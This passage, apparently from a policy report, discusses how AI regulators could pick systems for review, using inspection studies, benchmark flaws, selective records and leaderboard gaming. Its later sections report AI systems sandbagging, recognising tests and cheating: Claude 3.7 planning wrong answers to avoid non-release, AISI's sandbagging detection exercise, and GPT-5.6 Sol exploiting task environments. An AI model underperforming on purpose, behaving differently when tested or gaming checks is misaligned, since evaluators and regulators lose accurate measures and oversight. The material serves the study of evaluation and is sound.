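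A regulator of AI systems could easily repeat Chicago's mistake. If one team of reviewers finds problems in 40% of the systems it examines and another in 5%, a model trained on their results may mostly predict which team did the review. The regulator could check whether the teams themselves account for the gap by having both review a few of the same systems.

### Industrial plants in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits but too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, describes a trial with the state's pollution control board at 960 high-polluting plants. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left inspections at the other 479 unchanged. Each of the 481 plants was due at least one inspection a year, with a 66% chance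 of another in each of the three following quarters. This more than doubled the number of inspections, and officials had no say in which of these plants received the extra ones.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and that the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials chose themselves. An earlier version of the paper (2014) estimates that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. The regulator largely reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters, so an inspection that found a moderate violation had little effect.

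To estimate the value of the officials' judgement, Duflo and colleagues modelled a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. In this model, half the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. They then simulated assigning the same number of inspections at random, and found that the officials' choices reduced pollution three times as much. But they also judge the regulator's information about pollution to be poor, and estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

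In the worked example, tripling the number of problems found would require a correlation of just under 0.5. The comparison with the Gujarat study is loose, because that study measures the reduction in pollution and officials could visit the same plant many times.

The threefold figure depends on the assumption that officials choose plants to cut pollution. J-PAL notes that officials with this much freedom may be tempted to follow their own goals instead. If some of them did, the model's estimate of their judgement could be too high.

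The trial also qualifies the earlier argument for hiring more reviewers, which assumed that the regulator gives each new review to the next system on its ranked list. Gujarat assigned its extra inspections at random, and doubling the number of inspections this way achieved much less than it might have if officials had chosen where the extra ones went.

### Which gains did inspectors measure in the field?

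The most impressive figures all come from simulations, as the table shows.

| Case | Measured in the field | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | An inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or by 4% in the analysis planned in advance | Better targeting would have averted 1.9 to 2.2 times as many injuries |
| Chicago restaurants | No clear gain after the city adopted the model | Inspectors would have found 69% of violators in the first half of their visits instead of 55%, and found violators seven days earlier |
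| Gujarat plants | Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections that officials chose | Officials' choices reduced pollution three times as much as random ones |

The OSHA simulation is the most reliable of the three because OSHA had used a lottery to send inspectors to all sorts of workplaces on the lists. The researchers therefore knew what inspections achieve both at the workplaces a new rule would pick and at those it would skip.

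The Chicago simulation assumes that an inspector who found a violation on one day would have found it on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, because violations involving food temperature are more common in warm weather. In *Food Inspections*, a page about the project, Schenk describes the test as a "citywide experiment" in which inspectors found violations 25% faster, but the city's own account makes clear that the faster schedule was only simulated.

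Kannan and colleagues looked for signs that the model had helped in the years after the city adopted it. If inspectors were finding problems sooner, customers should have had fewer to complain about, and complaint inspections should have found violations no more often than before. But violation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. City staff thought this could reflect changes they had made after feedback from the state health department. The model may still have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of those changes.

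FINDER, a system tested in the field in Chicago, used Google search and location data to flag restaurants whose visitors later seemed to have food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found violations in 52.3% of the inspections it prompted, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. Kannan and colleagues caution that FINDER led to only 132 inspections while the city carried out 9,495 routine ones, and that it can flag a restaurant only after people fall ill.

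### What carries over to AI systems

The advantage of simple rules probably carries over to AI. A four-year average did nearly as well as machine learning for OSHA, and a short decision tree did nearly as well as a complex model in the German unemployment study. AI regulators also need simple rules because they have so little data to learn from. Chicago trained its model on about 17,000 inspections, and a regulator doing 20 reviews a year would need more than 800 years to collect as many. An OSHA inspection costs about $3,400, roughly a hundredth of the lowest estimate for an intensive review of an AI system. A regulator that reviews only flagged systems also learns nothing about the others.

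With so few reviews, a regulator would also struggle to find out whether its targeting works. It would need to review about 150 systems chosen by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a lottery and a signal with a correlation of 0.3, at the usual level of significance. At 20 reviews a year, that would take about 15 years.

One advantage of having only a few hundred systems is that experts can know many of them individually. The Gujarat officials had poor measurements but still seem to have chosen plants far better than a lottery would have. This somewhat supports letting experienced reviewers choose part of the list, though the officials had dealt with the same plants repeatedly and AI reviewers often face a new model.

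The speed of change is a larger obstacle. OSHA could use injury rates from two years earlier because a dangerous factory tends to stay dangerous, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Even restaurants can change too fast for past inspections to be a reliable guide. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) simulated ranking restaurants in Santa Clara County, California, by their past inspection scores. Inspecting the 30% ranked as riskiest caught 49% of major violations, compared with about 30% for a random selection. But the ranking flagged none of eight restaurants that officials later closed because of vermin. Five of the eight had scored between 82 and 91 out of 100 at their last inspection.

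Bhat and colleagues then added customer reviews from Google Maps and Yelp, counting only those posted after the last inspection. The method flagged seven of the eight restaurants, on average 117 days before they closed, along with two or three comparison restaurants. Eight cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the researchers tuned the weight they gave to reviews, so the method might do worse on new cases. But focusing on evidence since the last inspection would suit AI systems well. A regulator could give most weight to incidents, complaints and new tools since the last review, and treat a major new version as an unreviewed system.

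The way these agencies learn about harm is the hardest part of their approach to apply to AI. OSHA's workplaces each had several serious injuries a year, and about 15% of Chicago's inspections found a critical violation, so researchers could see which characteristics were associated with injuries or violations. The worst harms from AI may never have happened before, in which case past records can't show which systems are likely to cause them. A ranking trained on frequent, minor failures could predict those well and still miss the dangerous systems, much as the Santa Clara scores identified many ordinary violations but none of the vermin closures. For such harms, a regulator has to use expert judgement and direct tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate the harm averted, with far less opportunity to correct its mistakes than OSHA had.

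## How do noise, rare problems and one-sided records shrink the gain?

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities sometimes give wrong results even when nobody is trying to mislead the testers. The catch rates in the worked example depend on an assumed signal strength. In practice, a regulator can easily overestimate how good its signal is, and may not be able to correct the mistake from its own review records.

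### Measurement error

A regulator that runs the same automated test twice on the same systems will usually get somewhat different scores. The signal's reliability is the share of the variation between systems that reflects lasting differences and not chance. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 to describe how noise weakens a correlation. If only the signal is noisy, the formula becomes:

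observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the correlation between risk and a noise-free version of the signal. If it is 0.5 and the signal's reliability is 0.64, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. In the worked example, the regulator's 20 reviews would then find 5.3 problems on average instead of 6.5.

Repeating the test recovers part of the loss, at little expense if the test is automated and each run is cheap. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). Two runs raise the reliability from 0.64 to 0.78 and the finds to 5.8, and four runs raise the finds to 6.1.

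Repeating a test can't remove an error that every run shares. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader may favour certain systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this kind of error limits the reliability of a test with a single AI judge, however many questions the test has. For example, if real differences between systems have a variance of 4 and the judge's favouritism adds 1, reliability can't exceed 4/5, or 0.80. A second judge with different biases would raise the limit to 4/4.5, or 0.89.

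Small choices about how to run a test can also reverse a ranking. Li and Ni compared two small language models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, but Qwen led by 16.6 points with two. They found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks. A regulator that collects scores from developers who use different prompts could therefore rank systems wrongly even if each score is repeatable.

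Intensive reviews can also give noisy results, which makes a signal look worse than it is. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with human raters, whose average ratings for each occupation had a reliability of only about 0.09. Under the usual assumptions, even a perfect measure of the same thing would have a correlation of at most about 0.30 with those ratings. If expert reviewers disagreed that much about which AI systems have serious problems, a regulator might discard an excellent signal.

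Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability should correct for measurement noise, but it works badly when the reliability is a rough estimate. When Li and Ni tried the correction on two measures of how hard images are to classify, it gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, for 70 of 100 image classes. They recommend correcting only when the reliability is clearly above zero.

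### Rare problems

In the worked example, one system in ten has a serious problem, but the most dangerous faults are probably much rarer. The table shows what happens when a regulator screens 10,000 systems with a test that flags 90% of bad systems and only 10% of good ones. The last two columns are for the earlier regulator, which has 200 systems and can review 20, chosen either at random or from those the test flags.

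| Base rate | Bad systems flagged | Good systems flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Finds in 20 reviews, by lot | Finds in 20 reviews, using the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the test is no less accurate. Good systems outnumber bad ones by so much that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

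As the fault gets rarer, the test's advantage over the lottery grows from five times as many finds to almost nine, but the number of extra finds falls from 8 to 1.5 to 0.16. At $300,000 a review, each find costs $600,000 at the highest base rate, $3.6 million at the middle one and about $34 million at the lowest. Even the highest cost could be worth paying if the rare fault is catastrophic.

When problems are rare, reducing false alarms helps the regulator's reviewers far more than catching the last few bad systems. Suppose 0.1% of systems are bad, and a test flags 90% of them along with 10% of sound systems. Only 0.9% of its flags would be correct. Catching every bad system would raise that share to just 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 8.3%. But a regulator would struggle to confirm such a low rate. If its staff reviewed 20 sound systems and the test had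 flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a test is useful either. At the lowest base rate, a test that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of systems correctly but find none of the ones with problems.

### Faulty tests

Tests can also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then had people check the problems and released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

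According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. A regulator that reviewed the highest-scoring models would therefore have chosen much the same ones before and after the corrections. But a regulator that reviewed every model above a fixed score could have missed models that passed it only after the corrections.

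OpenAI also found mistakes in SWE-bench Verified that could affect rankings. The benchmark is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model has to fix a fault in the code, and the fix must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three engineers had checked each problem for flaws. It later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

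That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If none of them were solvable as written, a flawless model would have scored about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark would have had little room left to distinguish a very good model from a better one.

The models had also seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up rather than down. The problems came from public code, which developers use to train models. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one case, a test required an `edit_only` setting that the problem didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release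 notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it. Exposure can differ between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at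 least a third of the broken ones.

### Tests that show only a minimum

Passing a sound test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never raise a false alarm. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can only be correct or too low. The detection rate, k, measures how thoroughly the tests cover each level. If k is constant, the chance that testers fail to notice a system has crossed a danger threshold is:

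chance of missing the crossing = exp(−k × levels beyond the threshold)

If coverage varies, the detection rates for the separate levels are added instead. With k = 0.5, testers have a 61% chance of missing a system one level past the threshold and a 22% chance of missing one three levels past it.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and let systems become one level more dangerous at each time step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Their results match k = 2 and k = 0.5.

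| | Strong tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate of danger, once it has settled | about 0.5 levels | about 2 levels |
| Average delay before detection, if testers detect the crossing at all | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of missing the crossing altogether | almost zero | just under 10% |
| The same chance if k falls to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | about 40% |

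The last row describes evaluators who haven't had the time or money to write harder tests. If the threshold lies in the range they barely test, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% even for the stronger set.

Underestimating danger hurts a regulator that only ranks systems if the most dangerous ones are underestimated more than the rest, whereas a uniform underestimate would leave the order roughly unchanged. For example, systems at levels 7 and 9 may both appear to be at level 6, so the regulator can't tell which to review first and may not see that either is more dangerous than last year's systems. Bova and colleagues point out that a slowdown in measured danger could mean that progress has slowed or that testing has fallen behind.

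Putting all the effort into tests above the threshold doesn't solve this, because evaluators then see no upward trend before the threshold and may be unprepared when systems reach it. The paper advises dividing a fixed budget between harder tests and tests near the current estimate of danger. Its numbers are only illustrative. The researchers examined evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that detection rates are hard to infer from real results, so nobody can yet say which column of the table better describes current tests.

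### New settings

A signal that works well on one group of systems may fail on the next. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied this in a small version of the regulator's problem: choosing which of a model's answers to check when there is time to check only 5% of them. They had three open models answer questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and compared two warning signals:

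- The judge asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability that it gives to "yes".
- The probe is a small program that reads the model's internal activity while it is judging the answer. The researchers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe caught more of the errors than the judge in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points at a 5% capacity.

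One of these gains would not have shown up in AUROC, the usual summary of a signal's quality. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the Qwen model on GSM8K, it was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the judge, too close to tell which was better. But with the capacity to review 5% of answers, or 66, the probe caught 43 of the 107 errors and the judge caught 33. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC in effect averages the catch rate over every possible capacity, so it depends as much on performance when reviewers check 80% of answers as when they check 5%.

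A regulator that compares catch rates at its own capacity should also allow for the base rate, which limits how high the catch rate can be. On MATH, the Llama model got 49.4% of the answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of the answers could catch at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe caught 10.1%, which means nearly every answer it picked was wrong.

When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six transfers, by between 0.040 and 0.270. The largest fall was from 0.865 to 0.595, where 0.5 is random guessing. The same fall in the worked example would cut the number of problems found from about 9.8 to 3.3, if the scores of good and bad systems follow bell curves of equal width. The judge, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of the six cases.

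The experiment concerns individual answers, not whole systems. It also can't show why the probe failed, because the models' numerical precision and maximum answer length changed along with the dataset. But a regulator will often face several changes at once too, for instance if it calibrates a signal on chatbots and then applies it to coding agents built on newer models.

Simpler signals held up better. A detector that used only seven surface features, such as an answer's length and number of digits, never lost more than 0.030, but it still did worse than the judge in four of the six transfers. Gulati and Wunder recommend checking any trained signal against labelled examples from the new setting before relying on it. For a regulator, getting those examples means doing more intensive reviews.

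### One-sided records

The regulator also relies on those reviews alone to learn which systems have serious problems, and it doesn't review most systems. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this difficulty using bail decisions, among other cases. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only defendants who go home can miss their court date or commit another crime. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the recommendation was right. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, policing and financial auditing.

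Suppose a test in the worked example flags 60% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, which is 12 of the 20 bad systems and 18 of the 180 good ones. The regulator reviews 20 of these 30 and finds problems in 8 on average. Its records correctly show that about 40% of flagged systems are bad. The test also missed 8 bad systems, but the regulator has no record of them because it reviewed only flagged systems. Every problem in its records is therefore one the test caught, which makes the test appear to miss nothing.

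Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so a cheap test can seem to catch more disease than it does. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it back to 1983.

Past choices about what to review can also bias the next risk signal. Suppose large and small developers have 100 systems per group, with 10 bad ones in each, but the regulator thinks large developers are riskier. It gives them 18 of its 20 reviews and on average finds 1.8 bad systems among theirs and 0.2 among the small developers'. A model trained to treat unreviewed systems as safe would rate large developers as nine times as risky, and reviewers would go back to them the following year.

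Counting finds per review instead of finds per system removes that mistake on average. But two reviews of small developers will find nothing 81% of the time, so the regulator may still conclude that small developers are safe. And if its staff picked those two systems because of an unrecorded rumour or hunch, the results won't represent small developers in general. Bail judges likewise see how defendants behave in court, which the data don't record. The records can also depend on who did the checking, as with Chicago's strict and lenient restaurant inspectors.

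Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails when experts choose which cases to examine, even if the data include everything that influenced their choices. If reviewers have never examined a homework tutor, for example, there are no results to weight. The paper's alternative is to treat experts' consistent choices as evidence. If experienced reviewers always skip homework tutors, the regulator could record tutors as safe, but this fills the gap only if the experts are right.

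Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more people, so more outcomes are known. Researchers can let an algorithm choose which of those released people to jail until it matches the number jailed by a stricter judge, then compare the results. This requires many decision-makers with similar cases, but AI regulators have few reviewers. It would be simpler for them to review a random sample of the systems that the signal rates as safe.

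OpenAI's benchmark audits have the same gap. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't cover the other 362. That sample would tend to include tests that reject correct solutions but miss most tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 would usually seem to solve those problems.

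## How have developers and AI systems distorted the signals?

Noise and one-sided records weaken signals even when everyone is honest. Developers also have a lot to gain from influencing the signals, and some AI systems change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The documented cases include deliberate gaming, where someone alters a signal to mislead, and ordinary optimisation, where a developer improves a product on the measures customers look at. Other cases are suspected but unproven.

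Developers want high scores when they sell a model and low scores when a regulator judges its risk. If a developer inflates a general capability score, a regulator that ranks systems by capability may waste a review on a fairly weak model. If a developer understates a dangerous capability, the regulator may never review the system.

Some tests measure skills that interest both customers and regulators. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, attracts security companies and worries regulators, so a developer that made its model look unskilled would put off customers too. This makes developers somewhat less likely to understate the score, but only if customers and regulators see results for the same version of the model.

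### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on a leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard.

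Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually a lucky one. For N equally good versions, the expected inflation is:

inflation = standard error of one rating × average maximum of N standard normal draws

The second factor is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 13 points too high.

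Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that error.

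The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) independently estimates that choosing the best of 27 versions adds about 10 points for a typical number of votes at launch.

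Voters prefer a model with an 11-point lead in about 52% of contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. The smaller estimates seem more credible, so luck alone probably adds little. But on a crowded leaderboard, even a small gain can move a model up several places.

Much of what developers do on the leaderboard is ordinary optimisation. Arena argues that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. Developers can also train on the questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues added such data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would rise on the live leaderboard. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs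 the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models in the ranking.

Meta went further with Llama 4, in what is probably the clearest documented case of deliberate gaming by an AI developer. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard organisers' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version customised to please human voters. The organisers then added the publicly available version separately. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta and criticised its AI work harshly, but his account fits the organisers' statement.

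Arena has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025), the score of a model that its developer had tested anonymously stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) also covers models that join the leaderboard shortly before their official release. Their developers must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes any model that turns out to differ.

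These rules deal more with developers swapping one model for another than with developers choosing which scores to publish. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently the latest version of the policy, still lets developers test several versions in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three.

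The ranking also has weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models to calculate how far a dishonest developer could move a model up the ranking. Strategic votes, well-chosen questions or extra entries could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, or by up to 45 if combined. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes could raise a model two or three places.

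### Safety reports that leave things out

An Arena rating measures what voters like, so it is at best an indirect sign of danger. Developers' own reports on dangerous capabilities bear more directly on risk, but developers are tempted to make their models look safe in them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively, and warns of "safetywashing", or publishing safety information that makes a model look safer without making it safer.

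*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard with 28 criteria for what outsiders need to know about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

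In the o3 report, one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described how it had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated which results would have changed its conclusions.

Such gaps can change how a reader interprets a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one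 of the tests.

OpenAI's choice of test version also affected its results. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer, but SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends requiring it to identify every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
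| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

A regulator that reviewed a new model only if it scored higher than the previous model would have skipped o3 based on the first set of results and reviewed it based on the second.

None of this proves that a company meant to mislead anyone. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, and in that report OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test. Companies may also leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues judged the three reports by a standard that they had helped write and that didn't exist when the reports came out. Overall, they think reporting has become more detailed.

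### Staying under a compute threshold

A developer that wants to avoid the EU's rules for the largest models has a reason to keep its training compute below 10^25 FLOP, or at least to report a figure below it. No documented case seems to exist of a developer doing this to escape the rules. The ways of doing it fall between what people have observed and what is merely possible:

- Training more efficiently is observed, and GPT-5 is a likely example, but lower costs are reason enough to do so.
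- Using a large model to write training data for a smaller one is observed too. Whether anyone does it to stay under a threshold is unknown.
- Choosing a favourable way to count is possible. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the final training run and 0.4 × 10^25 for a larger model's work on the training data. The total is above the threshold if both count, and below it if only the final run does.
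- Reporting a false figure is possible, but it would be fraud rather than a dispute over counting.

One way to test the suspicion is to look for an unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, as Johnson and colleagues did for workplaces near OSHA's cut-offs. For AI models the test would be weak, because few models are near the threshold and outsiders often have to estimate their compute. Even a clear cluster wouldn't prove evasion, since a developer might have actually built a smaller model, not just reported a smaller one, because a slightly larger model wasn't worth the extra legal duties.

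### Systems that recognise a test

AI systems can also distort the signals. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect a test and switch to a low-emission mode. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to keep replication slow, so they checked it during particular test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and fast the rest of the time.

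Language models can recognise tests and reason about them. In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was given biology questions and told that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%. It then concluded that the exercise was probably a test of its ethics and gave the correct answers, so the score was accurate only because the model changed its mind about what was being tested. A single transcript can't show how often this happens. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on tests of this kind of awareness as not particularly impressive, but expected them to rise.

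Their paper also shows how much the value of test results depends on whether a system can tell a test from real use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant has harmful aims, and that an assistant with such aims would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If it completes 1,000 test tasks without writing insecure code, the chance that it has harmful aims falls below 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

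If a harmful assistant recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, only 100 tests would be informative, and the chance would fall only to 27%. If it recognised all of them, passing would provide no evidence, and the chance would stay at 50%. Adding more tests that the assistant recognises wouldn't help.

### Can testers detect deliberate underperformance?

When a model hides what it can do, AI researchers call it sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an exercise that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviours meant to confuse investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

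The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them. They classified only one correctly, catching one sandbagging model, missing the other and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. Only one of their four accusations was right, although two of the five models were sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

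The table gives the outcome for each method, including some that the two teams tried together after the contest, when everyone knew the answers.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed a sandbagging model and cast suspicion on honest ones |
| Trying prompts meant to bring out full ability | Unreliable |
| Posing as different kinds of user (after the contest) | No promise |
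| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | Correct for one sandbagging model, but also false alarms |
| Looking for signs of sandbagging in internal activity (after the contest) | Some promise |
| Breaking internal activity into separate features (after the contest) | Some promise |
| Disturbing the model with random noise (after the contest) | Some promise |
| Training on a correct example from the same test | Restored full ability in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved honest ones too |
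| Training on examples from other tests | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

The exercise can't provide reliable detection rates because it used so few models and only one team of investigators. The first team also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, as a malicious developer might, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models that came to sandbag in another way could be easier or harder to catch. In an easier trial round, where the first team made only a token effort, reading answers and varying prompts mostly worked, but one sandbagging model went undetected.

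Training on a correct example worked, and that could matter more for screening than the failure to identify which models were sandbagging. A regulator that ranks systems by ability needs each system's full score but doesn't have to know whether a low score was deliberate. If an honest model also improves with a little training, the higher score may be a better estimate of what it can do. But the regulator would need the developer's permission to train the model, and the method may work less well on sandbagging that nobody built in on purpose.

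Detection also takes a lot of work. The first phase took 32 person-hours per model, so checking 200 systems as thoroughly would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI system can also raise its score by cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

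The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may underestimate it, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out leaves no results for several of the long tasks that are most informative about such a capable model, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

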